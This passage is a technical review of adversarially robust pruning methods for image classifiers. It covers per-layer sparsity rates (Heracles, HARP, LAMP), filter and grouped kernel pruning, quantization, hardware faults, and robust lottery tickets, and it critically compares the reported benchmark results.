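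The results on SVHN are less consistent. S2AP loses four of the 24 comparisons, two by a negligible amount and two by several points. Both of the larger losses are on WRN-28-4. The table shows HYDRA's results on that network before and after fine-tuning.

| Sparsity | HYDRA, mask only | S2AP, mask only | HYDRA, fine-tuned | S2AP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49.43% | 47.50% | 42.95% | 44.64% |
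| 90% | 43.80% | 45.66% | 36.29% | 38.32% |
| 95% | 48.01% | 48.35% | 43.99% | 38.89% |
| 99% | 40.57% | 38.84% | 31.24% | 42.43% |

After fine-tuning, S2AP scores 11 points higher than HYDRA at 99% sparsity and five points lower at 95%, although before fine-tuning its mask was slightly worse at 99% and slightly better at 95%. Fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy in seven of the eight cases, sometimes by more than nine points. Sehwag and colleagues had seen a smaller drop with the same network and data, and suspected that the learning rate jumped too sharply between pruning and fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, the large differences on WRN-28-4 reflect unstable fine-tuning rather than how well either method chooses weights. It is worth measuring robust accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, and keeping the better network.

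On ImageNet, S2AP improves robust accuracy in all eight comparisons. With HYDRA and a ResNet-50, robust accuracy rises from 20.13% to 24.23% at 90% sparsity and from 11.40% to 12.67% at 99%. The gains are mostly larger than on CIFAR-10. The mask search lasted only ten epochs and fine-tuning only 25, so the original method may have had less time to recover from a poor mask.

The evidence on why S2AP works is mixed. S2AP generally flattens the loss, but only slightly. For a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP to 80% sparsity, the largest test perturbation to the scores raised the loss by 0.203 with S2AP and 0.221 without. Piras and colleagues also suggest that S2AP helps by keeping the mask stable, which they measure by how far it drifts from the first mask of the search. With S2AP, the mask drifts less on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4 but often drifts more on VGG16, especially at lower sparsity. Robustness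 improves on VGG16 too, so stability in this sense can't be the whole explanation.

S2AP's benefit seems to come specifically from perturbing the scores. When HYDRA pruned a ResNet-18 to 90% sparsity, perturbing the weights instead during the mask search gave 45.19% robust accuracy before fine-tuning, compared with 48.06% for S2AP and 47.41% for HYDRA with no perturbation.

The extra gradient step lengthens the search by 6% to 23%, depending on the network and data. On one graphics processor, 20 epochs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27. These times cover only the mask search. Perturbing the weights during fine-tuning adds a similar step to every batch, and on CIFAR-10 that stage is five times as long as the search.

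## Choosing how much to remove from each layer, and in what form

In tests so far, HYDRA and ADMM have removed the same share of weights from every layer. At 99% sparsity, changing only the share removed from each layer can improve robustness about as much as learning which weights to keep. Speed depends on whether pruning removes single weights or whole filters.

### How an equal rate can cut off a small layer

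Suppose a network has 4 inputs, 50 hidden units and 200 outputs. Its first layer has 200 weights and its second has 10,000. Pruning it to 99% sparsity leaves 102 weights, which can be divided between the two layers in different ways.

| Division | First layer keeps | Second layer keeps | Hidden units that receive any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 2 of 200 | 100 of 10,000 | at most 2 |
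| Unequal rates | 50 of 200 | 52 of 10,000 | up to 50 |

With equal rates, at least 48 hidden units output the same value for every image. If the second layer's weights are spread evenly over the hidden units, about 96 of its 100 remaining weights do not help distinguish images. A better mask could attach all 100 to the two units that still respond to the image, but the second layer would then receive only two numbers that depend on the input. Moving 48 weights from the second layer to the first removes this bottleneck without increasing the total number of weights.

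VGG16 has the same problem on CIFAR-10. Its first layer has 1,728 weights, and pruning every layer at the same rate to reach 99.9% sparsity leaves only one or two of them. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) reports that BCS-P, which prunes during training, kept only two weights in that layer even though it can vary the rate between layers. The resulting network did no better than guessing, which the paper attributes to the input layer.

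### Searching for rates by trial and error

In 2022, Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, in *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduced Heracles, which finds a rate for each layer by reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually comes to prefer actions that score well. Heracles works through the network one layer at a time:

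1. It describes the current layer with eleven numbers, including its shape, its size and how much the earlier layers have already lost.
2. From these, it predicts what share of the layer to keep, and adds some random noise to explore alternatives.
3. It lowers that share if keeping so much would leave too little for the layers still to come.
4. It prunes the layer by magnitude and moves on to the next.
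5. After the last layer, it measures clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD on 5,000 held-out training images. The sum of the two is the score for the whole run.

The cap in the third step keeps the network within its size limit. If layer l has nₗ weights and keeps a share aₗ, the whole network may keep k weights, and every later layer must keep at least a share a_min, then the largest share allowed is

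$$a_l^{\max} = \frac{k - \sum_{i<l} a_i n_i - a_{\min}\sum_{i>l} n_i}{n_l}$$

In the two-layer example, with k = 102 and a minimum of 0.5%, the second layer keeps at least 50 weights, so the first can keep at most 52 of its 200.

Heracles chooses random pruning rates for 100 runs and then learns for another 300. It doesn't fine-tune the network within a run, so the search rewards rates that work well immediately after pruning. HYDRA or ADMM then uses the rates it finds instead of the same rate for every layer. The table shows the effect on VGG16 on CIFAR-10, measured with ten-step PGD. Removing a filter also removes the channel it produces, so channel pruning and filter pruning are nearly the same.

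| What is pruned | Share kept | HYDRA, equal | HYDRA, Heracles | ADMM, equal | ADMM, Heracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 50% | 39.82% | 47.06% | 43.60% | 46.16% |
| Channels | 10% | 10.00% | 38.70% | 32.65% | 41.38% |
| Single weights | 10% | 45.66% | 47.11% | 44.37% | 45.31% |
| Single weights | 1% | 39.40% | 41.44% | 31.10% | 33.02% |

The gains are largest for channel pruning. When HYDRA keeps 10% of the channels, equal rates across layers break the network completely, while Heracles's rates give 38.70% robust accuracy. Part of this gain may come from leaving the first layer's channels unpruned, a rule Zhao and colleagues set by hand. When HYDRA keeps 50% of the channels, Heracles's rates give slightly higher robust accuracy than the dense network's 46.35%, probably because the pruned network has had extra training.

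For single weights, the gains are only one or two points on VGG16 and often smaller on residual networks such as ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best rates for single weights are often close to equal across layers, but their search probably missed better ones. Their training curves show that it didn't settle on a good strategy at 99% sparsity, and later methods found much better rates for the same architectures. On average, the search also took 4.6 times as long for single weights as for channels.

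### Learning rates and scores together

HARP, the method of Zhao and Wressnegger, replaces the trial runs with gradient descent. It keeps HYDRA's importance scores and adds one trainable number rₗ for each layer, which sets the share of weights the layer keeps:

$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l)$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the share always lies between a_min and 1. HARP sets a_min to a tenth of the target share, which prevents it from removing a layer entirely. But this protects small layers little, since at a target of 1%, the minimum for VGG16's first layer is fewer than two weights.

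The method then adjusts the rates r and the scores s together to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot M(s,r), x_i + \delta_i, y_i) + c \cdot \max\left(\frac{\sum_l a_l n_l}{k} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

The first term is the same worst-case loss as in HYDRA. The second penalizes networks with more than k weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If k is 110,000 and the network keeps 1.1 million weights, the penalty is 9c. At 165,000 weights it is 0.5c. At or below k it is zero, so removing more weights doesn't reduce it further.

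The penalty limits the total number of weights kept, but training determines how they are divided among layers. Raising the share kept from 1% to 10% in VGG16's first layer adds only about 156 weights. The same change in one of its largest convolutional layers, which has 2.36 million weights, adds about 212,000. The penalty therefore has little effect on the share kept in the first layer, and training can raise that share to reduce the robust loss.

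To decide whether a layer should keep more weights, HARP uses HYDRA's estimates gᵢθᵢ of how much restoring each weight would change the loss, and combines them over all the weights in the layer. If they are mostly negative, keeping more of the layer would lower the loss, so HARP raises the fraction of weights it keeps there.

Pruning starts with the same rate in every layer, set to keep more weights than the target, for example 10% when the target is 1%. At first c is small, so training mainly lowers the robust loss. The value of c then rises in steps until the network reaches the target size, and stays fixed while the rates and scores continue to adjust. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, pruning takes 20 epochs and adversarial fine-tuning takes another 100, the same schedule as HYDRA.

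### What HARP gains

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP with ADMM and HYDRA, starting each method from the same dense networks. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with PGD. The SVHN figures are averages of the separate accuracies for each of the ten digits, because some digits are much more common than others.

| Network and data | Dense | ADMM, 99% | HYDRA, 99% | HARP, 99% | ADMM, 99.9% | HYDRA, 99.9% | HARP, 99.9% |
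|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.30% | 37.64% | 40.89% | 45.58% | 18.80% | 23.97% | 34.32% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 42.12% | 32.21% | 36.15% | 42.48% | 16.29% | 19.74% | 32.16% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 43.56% | 35.47% | 42.40% | 42.07% | 10.00% | 16.49% | 34.31% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 43.59% | 27.39% | 36.24% | 42.36% | 10.00% | 11.99% | 32.47% |

On CIFAR-10, HARP removes 99% of the weights without measurable loss of robustness, and clean accuracy falls by less than three points. At 99.9% sparsity, robust accuracy falls by ten or eleven points and clean accuracy by about twenty, but HYDRA and ADMM lose far more.

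Whether HARP outperforms HYDRA on SVHN depends on the attack. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and pruned to 99% sparsity, HARP reaches 57.80% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 49.10% for HYDRA. Under AutoAttack, HARP reaches only 36.42%, compared with 40.68% for HYDRA. HARP's accuracy is 21 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the dense network's is 15 points lower, which suggests that PGD overstates the pruned network's robustness.

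On ImageNet, a dense ResNet-50 has 28.79% accuracy under AutoAttack. With HARP and HYDRA, accuracy is 22.57% and 19.88% at 90% sparsity, and 11.24% and 10.09% at 99%. Choosing better pruning rates for each layer doesn't prevent this large drop, probably because ImageNet leaves the network with fewer weights to spare in any layer.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts of HARP separately. One version learned each layer's pruning rate and ranked weights by magnitude. The other learned the scores for ranking weights and pruned every layer at the same rate. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack.

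| Network and sparsity | Rates only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 46.64% | 43.69% | 50.36% |
| VGG16, 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 27.54% | 35.92% | 39.39% |
| VGG16, 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |

Learning the rates helps more than learning the scores at 99% sparsity, but less at 99.9%. When only a thousandth of the weights remain, the choice of which ones to keep matters a great deal, even if every layer keeps a sensible number.

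The size of HARP's lead at 99.9% sparsity is somewhat doubtful, because layer rates can't explain the whole gap between HARP and HYDRA. HARP's version with equal rates learns scores in essentially the same way as HYDRA, and the two give similar results at 99% sparsity. At 99.9%, HYDRA has only 26.33% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 20.58% on VGG16 under the same attack, about 10 and 13 points less than HARP's version with equal rates. Some difference in training must account for that.

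### LAMP, a formula that costs almost nothing

LAMP, which Jaeho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary networks, sets layer rates without any training. Plain global magnitude pruning compares weights directly across layers, so a layer whose weights all happen to be small can disappear. LAMP first gives each weight a score that depends on the other weights in its layer:

$$\text{score}(\theta_i) = \frac{\theta_i^2}{\sum_{j:\,|\theta_j| \ge |\theta_i|} \theta_j^2}$$

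The denominator is the sum of the squares of the weight itself and every larger weight in the same layer. LAMP then keeps the weights with the highest scores in the whole network. It ranks the weights within a layer in the same order as magnitude pruning, so the formula only changes how many weights each layer keeps.

Consider a network with two weights in layer A and four in layer B.

| Layer | Weight | LAMP score |
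|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 |

If only three weights can stay, global magnitude pruning keeps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which removes all of layer A's weights. LAMP keeps 0.9, 0.8 and layer A's 0.5. It gives the largest weight in every layer a score of 1, so no layer loses all its weights unless there are fewer weights to keep than layers. A weight scores low when other weights in its layer are much larger, because removing it then changes the layer relatively little.

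In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, LAMP raises the AutoAttack accuracy of a magnitude-pruned ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity from 30.04%, with equal pruning rates across layers, to 36.98%. That nearly matches ADMM and is within two points of HYDRA, though both used equal rates and started from different dense networks. Magnitude pruning did so poorly at high sparsity largely because it removed too much from some layers.

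Zhao and Wressnegger also ran ADMM and HYDRA with the per-layer rates from LAMP and from ERK, an older rule that uses only the layers' shapes and keeps a larger share of the weights in small layers. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Method and rates | ResNet-18, 99% | ResNet-18, 99.9% | VGG16, 99% | VGG16, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, equal | 42.31% | 20.62% | 37.54% | 17.46% |
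| ADMM, ERK | 48.38% | 33.06% | 43.30% | 29.11% |
| ADMM, LAMP | 48.28% | 34.05% | 46.39% | 32.39% |
| HYDRA, equal | 45.84% | 26.33% | 41.47% | 20.58% |
| HYDRA, ERK | 49.17% | 35.09% | 45.05% | 34.32% |
| HYDRA, LAMP | 50.07% | 35.91% | 47.96% | 36.01% |
| HARP | 50.36% | 39.39% | 48.71% | 37.36% |

ADMM with LAMP's rates beats HYDRA with equal rates everywhere in the table. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA with LAMP comes within a point of HARP, so someone with a working HYDRA pipeline can get most of the benefit by changing a few lines of code. HARP has a clearer advantage on ResNet-18 at 99.9%.

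LAMP and ERK take little compute, but they don't work everywhere. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, both made HYDRA's results worse, while HARP's learned rates improved them. The three methods also differ in which layers they prune least. On VGG16 at 99.9% sparsity, LAMP keeps more in the middle of the network, HARP keeps more near the input and output, and ERK keeps a large share of the first fully connected layer. Since all three do much better than equal rates, avoiding severe bottlenecks probably matters more than finding one exact set of rates.

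### Measuring how sensitive each layer is

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, set the rates for channel pruning by testing how much damage each layer can do when its weights change. They generate adversarial examples once against the dense network. For each layer in turn, they then change that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on those examples, and keep the total change below a fixed fraction of the layer's norm. The layer's module robustness sensitivity (MRS) is the resulting rise in loss:

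$$\text{MRS}_l = L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_l^{\text{perturbed}}) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_l)$$

Layers with a low MRS lose more channels. If r is the overall pruning ratio, layer l loses the share

$$p_l = r \cdot \frac{1/\text{MRS}_l}{\sum_j 1/\text{MRS}_j}$$

up to a fixed maximum. (A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) With sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.1 in a two-layer network, the second layer loses five times as large a share as the first. As printed, the formula makes the shares add up to r across layers when they should average r. In a 16-layer network with r = 50%, the average layer would lose only 3% of its channels, so anyone implementing the method needs to multiply by the number of layers.

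Bai and colleagues also claim that the choice of pruning criterion matters much less than fine-tuning. They pruned a ResNet by magnitude, by LAMP, and by a Taylor criterion that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal. With about half the computation removed, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 47.96% and 48.78% with all three criteria. On VGG16 it was between 53.24% and 55.39%. Fine-tuning made a larger difference on Tiny-ImageNet, where mixing in adversarial examples raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under PGD from about 8% to 21% whichever criterion they used, with about three quarters of the computation removed. When they also based the pruning rates on MRS, accuracy reached 24% or 25%, though that version removed slightly less computation.

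Their setup makes fine-tuning look especially important. The dense ResNet had 92.26% clean accuracy but only 10.96% under AutoAttack, so fine-tuning had to create most of the robustness that other methods inherit from a robust dense network. They also removed only half the computation, which leaves enough channels to work with under any reasonable criterion. HYDRA's large gains over magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity, with adversarial fine-tuning in both cases, show that the criterion can matter a lot when few weights remain. S2AP's small final gains support a weaker version of the claim, that fine-tuning evens out differences between masks that are already good.

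Bai and colleagues' absolute figures need checking. Ordinary networks usually have almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack at 8/255, so 10.96% is suspiciously high. Their pruned VGG16, at 55.39%, is also ten points more robust than any of the dense VGG16s that Zhao and Wressnegger trained for CIFAR-10. In their comparison with other methods "at 90% sparsity", their ResNet-18 is actually at 84.42%, and the same series of figures appears elsewhere in their results as reductions in computation. Their lead over other methods isn't reliable evidence until someone repeats the comparison at equal size.

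### Why scattered zeros bring little speed

Ordinary processors multiply matrices quickly because they read blocks of neighbouring numbers and reuse each number many times. A zero in a block takes as long to multiply as any other value. To skip the zeros, the program has to store and look up the positions of the remaining weights and fetch inputs from scattered places in memory, which can take longer than the multiplications it saves.

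For example, a 64 by 64 matrix needs 4,096 multiplications per input. If 90% of its weights are zero but scattered, a standard routine still performs all 4,096. If pruning instead removes 44 rows and 44 columns, a 20 by 20 matrix remains. It has about as many weights as the scattered version has nonzero weights, but a standard routine needs only 400 multiplications.

According to Zhong, You and colleagues in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, scattered zeros save time only with special indexing, specially written operations, sparse-matrix libraries, or dedicated hardware. Scattered pruning is still useful when memory is the limit, because the compressed file is smaller on any device.

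Papers on robust pruning usually report how many weights were removed or how many operations were saved. A network's running time and energy use also depend on memory traffic and on how well the smaller layers fit the processor, so someone choosing between two pruned networks for a particular device should time both on it.

### What filter pruning costs in robustness

Sehwag and colleagues also ran HYDRA with scores for whole filters. Removing 50% of the filters this way lowered robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, while choosing the filters by magnitude lowered it to 34.7%. Learned scores therefore work better than magnitude for filters too, but the loss is much larger than when HYDRA removes individual weights. Removing 95% of VGG16's individual weights lowered robust accuracy by only about three points.

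Part of the difference comes from whether pruning is measured in filters or weights. When every layer loses half its filters, each remaining filter also loses half its input channels, so most layers keep only a quarter of their weights. Removing 50% of the filters therefore gives about 75% weight sparsity, which is still much less than 95%.

Piras and colleagues' benchmark compares methods by the share of weights removed, which avoids this confusion. The table shows its results for filter pruning on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, as reprinted by Bai and colleagues.

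| Method | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-18, 75% | ResNet-18, 90% | VGG16, 50% | VGG16, 75% | VGG16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% | 39.67% | 37.74% | 31.79% |
| PwoA | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% | 30.15% | 24.91% | 18.39% |
| HARP | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% | 40.01% | 39.14% | 35.62% |
| TwinRep | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% | 43.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |

On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, HARP has 45.40% robust accuracy when it prunes individual weights and 41.59% when it prunes whole filters, a drop of about four points. The drop is over six points for ADMM and nearly 17 for PwoA. Training only on unaltered images, as PwoA does, seems to fail sooner when pruning removes whole filters.

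TwinRep, which prunes during adversarial training, is the exception. Going from 50% to 90% sparsity lowers its accuracy by only 1.3 points on ResNet-18 and one point on VGG16. Its lead is less clear on SVHN, where HARP slightly beats it on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity (45.25% to 45.10%). TwinRep's accuracy there rises from 37.33% to 45.28% when sparsity goes from 50% to 75%, which suggests that its training is sometimes unstable.

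The Heracles experiments also suggest that the loss from filter pruning can be reduced. Much of that loss came from pruning every layer at the same rate, and HYDRA recovered seven points on VGG16 when each layer had its own rate.

### Removing kernels in groups

Grouped kernel pruning is designed to keep more of the flexibility of unstructured pruning without leaving scattered zeros. Each filter in a convolutional layer contains one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every input channel. Removing kernels individually would leave scattered zeros, so the method divides the filters into equal-sized groups and removes the kernels for the same input channels from every filter in a group. The layer then becomes several smaller dense layers side by side, a standard form known as grouped convolution.

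A layer with six input channels and six filters contains 36 kernels. Filter pruning could halve that number by removing three filters. Grouped kernel pruning could instead keep all six filters, divide them into three pairs, and keep a different set of three input channels for each pair. Both methods leave 18 kernels, but the second still produces six output channels.

Zhong and colleagues add a preference for smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. Earlier work had linked rough kernels to a reliance on fine, high-frequency detail in images, which an attacker can change easily. Pruning seemed to increase this reliance in their tests on CIFAR-10 images with the coarser patterns filtered out. At one filter setting, an unpruned ResNet-56 classified 50.77% of the images correctly, compared with between 55.47% and 57.49% for three networks pruned by other methods.

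SR-GKP sorts the filters by smoothness and divides them into groups, each with a similar mix of smoother and less smooth filters. It then searches for the kernels to keep, several candidates at a time, and scores them on both their smoothness and how different they are from each other. After a single round of pruning, it fine-tunes the network on unaltered images.

With about 44% of the weights removed, SR-GKP gave a ResNet-56 up to 94.08% clean accuracy and up to 44.85% under PGD, compared with 93.24% and 42.58% for the unpruned network. The PGD results are very weak evidence of robustness. The unpruned network was trained ordinarily, so its 42.58% accuracy at 8/255 suggests that the attack was weak. The attack used only three steps of 2/255, so unless it started from a random point, it could change a pixel value by at most 6/255, less than the 8/255 allowed. Zhong and colleagues also report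 the best training epoch separately for each measure, so the highest clean and PGD accuracies may come from different versions of the network.

The one adversarially trained network in Zhong and colleagues' comparison, pruned with Ye and colleagues' ADMM method, had 78.37% clean accuracy and 61.15% accuracy under the same PGD attack. It did worse than SR-GKP under FGSM with a budget of 0.1. The size of the perturbation explains this better than the type of attack, because 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual training budget, and the same network lost only three points under FGSM at 0.01. Zhong and colleagues instead interpret the result as a failure to generalise to other attacks.

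SR-GKP shrinks ordinary networks well, but there is no convincing evidence that it makes them robust. Grouped kernel pruning could still suit robust networks, because it keeps more outputs than filter pruning at the same network size. Testing this would require adversarial training before and after pruning, and evaluation with a stronger attack.

### Storing the remaining weights in fewer bits

Quantization reduces storage further, no matter which weights were pruned. Sehwag and colleagues stored the weights of networks pruned with HYDRA in 8 bits instead of 32 and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. ATMC had a similarly small loss with 8-bit weights, although it learned its stored values during training.

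Moderate pruning combined with quantization can be better than extreme pruning alone. Removing 95% of the weights and storing the rest in 8 bits reduces weight storage by a factor of 80, compared with 100 for removing 99% and keeping 32 bits. The compression is slightly lower, but with HYDRA, VGG16 is seven points more robust at 95% sparsity than at 99%.

When the zeros are scattered, having to store the positions of the remaining weights reduces this advantage. Han and colleagues reported an overhead of 15.6%, or 5 bits per 32-bit weight. The same 5 bits would add 62.5% to an 8-bit weight. Filter pruning has no such overhead because it leaves dense layers. Barsbey and colleagues also recommend combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation.

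### Faults in the hardware

A pruned network may also run on a defective chip. A stuck-at-zero fault permanently fixes a stored weight at zero. This has the same effect as pruning the weight, except that nobody chose it and no fine-tuning follows. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested whether robust networks tolerate such faults and whether pruning makes them more fragile.

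They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, first on unaltered images for ten epochs and then on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images for five more. They removed between 20% and 80% of the weights by magnitude across the whole network and retrained it. They then simulated faults by setting randomly chosen remaining weights to zero, a further 10% at a time. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, a common setting for MNIST. Each figure is the mean of five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

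| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% faults | 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17 ± 0.92% | 60.47 ± 29.54% | 11.33 ± 0.22% |
| 20% | 92.25 ± 1.52% | 71.07 ± 10.55% | 11.87 ± 1.11% |
| 40% | 91.26 ± 1.27% | 81.07 ± 4.67% | 12.50 ± 2.02% |
| 60% | 92.32 ± 1.27% | 78.95 ± 7.37% | 11.38 ± 0.05% |
| 80% | 89.59 ± 1.28% | 54.82 ± 17.83% | 11.75 ± 1.45% |

Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. At a 40% fault rate, networks with 40% or 60% of their weights pruned did best on average, but the results varied widely over only five runs, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. Which weights fail seems to matter as much as how many fail. At an 80% fault rate, every network performed close to random guessing.

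Adversarial training made the network less tolerant of faults. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of an ordinarily trained network, and the gap was clear beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that missing weights push the decision boundary back towards the data, but they did not test this. Adversarial training also ran for five more epochs, which could account for part of the difference.

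A chip with 40% of its weights stuck at zero is probably an extreme case, and the software simulation leaves out the analogue noise of real devices. The highest sparsity tested was 80%, on an easy dataset where the network had more weights than it needed. A network at 99% sparsity has far fewer spare weights, and a few faults in a small first layer could harm it in the same way as pruning every layer at the same rate. It would be sensible to zero some of the remaining weights at random and measure robust accuracy again before putting such a network on hardware that may develop faults.

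## Finding a robust sparse subnetwork before training

Most of the methods so far begin with a dense robust network that nobody will deploy. If we knew in advance which small part of it would matter, we could limit the compute-intensive adversarial training to that part.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, propose that a dense network with random starting weights θ₀ contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match it. Trained alone from the same starting weights, the subnetwork reaches at least the accuracy of the whole network in no more training steps. They call it a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw good starting values. Their search for one goes as follows:

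1. Give the dense network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, smallest first.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Repeat from the second step until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

The fourth step is the new one. This search discards the trained weights and keeps only the mask, whereas Han and colleagues' pipeline continues training from those weights.

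If each round removes 20% of the weights that are left, a share of 0.8ⁿ remains after n rounds.

| Rounds | Weights left | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Frankle and Carbin report 51.3%, 21.1% and 3.6% after 3, 7 and 15 rounds. Their figures are slightly higher because they prune the output layer at half the rate. To reach sparsity s in n rounds, each round has to remove a share 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n) of the survivors, which is 20.6% for 90% sparsity in ten rounds. (The formula printed in their paper would give 1.6% and leave 85% of the weights in place.)

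On MNIST, a small fully connected network learned fastest with about 21% of its weights, and with 3.6% it still matched the dense network. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights, the networks learned more slowly the more they were pruned, and their accuracy began to fall at 21% of the weights instead of 2.9%. A good mask was therefore not enough without the original starting weights.

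### What would confirm the robust version

The robust version of the hypothesis replaces ordinary training with adversarial training, and accuracy with robust accuracy. A robust ticket must match the dense network's robust accuracy under the same attack and budget, without losing much clean accuracy.

The subnetwork with its original starting weights also has to outperform the same mask with new random weights. If the new weights do just as well, the search has found a good sparse architecture, which is useful but doesn't show that the starting values matter. A failed search is informative only if a network of the target size is large enough to train adversarially.

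### The dispute over robust tickets

An experiment on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 40 PGD steps, led Ye and colleagues to doubt that robust tickets exist. They adversarially trained a network with two convolutional layers at several widths, then trained narrower networks that inherited their starting weights from wider ones. Halving the width removes about three quarters of the weights. The table shows robust accuracy.

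| Width of source | Source network | Narrowed to 8 | Narrowed to 4 | Narrowed to 2 | Narrowed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.65% | 95.49% | 91.63% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 8 | 93.51% | – | 94.66% | 90.19% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 91.38% | – | – | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 11.35% | – | – | – | 11.35% |

Six of the ten narrowed networks, all with a width of 1 or 2, gave the same answer for every image. All three networks at widths 4 and 8 worked, and two of them were more robust than the network they came from. The width-4 network that inherited its weights from width 8 beat the width-4 network with its own random start, by 94.66% to 91.38%. The table arguably supports the hypothesis for the larger networks, but the test is indirect because Ye and colleagues used inherited weights for whole narrower layers instead of pruning single weights by magnitude.

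Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues (2019), in *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion by running the lottery ticket search with adversarial training. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, list results for Cosentino and colleagues' method on a fully connected MNIST network. Robust accuracy was 60.14% with 51.3% of the weights left and 57.60% with 8.7% left, so pruning evidently did little harm over that range. However, both figures are far below the robust accuracy of Shi and colleagues' own dense network, which is about 91%. Removing half the weights of an MNIST network should not lower robust accuracy by 31 points, so the two studies probably trained or attacked their networks differently.

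The strongest evidence for robust tickets comes from larger networks on CIFAR-10. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) prunes once, by magnitude, and uses a low learning rate during the search. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) prunes over several rounds and compares weights across the whole network. The table shows their results at 80% sparsity and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

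| Study and network | Attack | Dense, clean | Ticket, clean | Dense, robust | Ticket, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, VGG-16 | PGD, 10 steps | 77.21% | 76.48% | 44.78% | 45.73% |
| Li, WRN-34-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 86.21% | 87.72% | 49.32% | 49.28% |
| Wang, VGG16 | PGD, 100 steps | 78.57% | 79.30% | 44.68% | 45.16% |
| Wang, ResNet-18 | PGD, 100 steps | 82.84% | 81.41% | 49.40% | 48.19% |

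All four tickets come within about a point of the dense network. The small gains are not good evidence of an improvement, since the VGG-16 ticket is the best of five training lengths and the dense network was trained for only one. Li and colleagues also ran the control with new random weights, and the tickets learned faster and ended up more accurate than the control.

Tickets lose more robust accuracy beyond 90% sparsity. Between 90% and 95%, robust accuracy falls from 45.15% to 40.10% for Wang and colleagues' VGG16 and from 47.36% to 39.35% for their ResNet-18. (They count each round's pruning as a share of the original weights, so four rounds of 20% remove 80%. In the table of rounds above, each round removes a share of the remaining weights, so four rounds would remove 59%.) In ordinary training, tickets for the same architectures kept their accuracy to about 88% and 92% sparsity. Wang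 and colleagues suggest that a robust ticket needs more weights because its decision boundary is more complicated.

### Why the first search failed

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training failed in Ye and colleagues' experiment because the network was too small. When they pruned 80% of a similar network with two convolutional layers, adversarial training on MNIST again produced a model that predicted the same digit for every image, with 11.42% accuracy. When they repeated the experiment on MNIST with VGG-16, they found winning tickets.

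They describe this as a lack of capacity, but the width-1 network that Ye and colleagues made by pruning was robust, so capacity isn't the problem. A network of that size has too few spare weights for adversarial training to find the robust solution from the starting values, and resetting the weights removes the benefit of pruning a trained network.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that Ye and colleagues shrank every layer by the same factor. This can turn a small layer into a bottleneck, while a global search can leave that layer mostly intact. This explanation also fits the table, since a width-1 network has only two filters in its first layer. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other by running global and layer-by-layer searches on the same small network.

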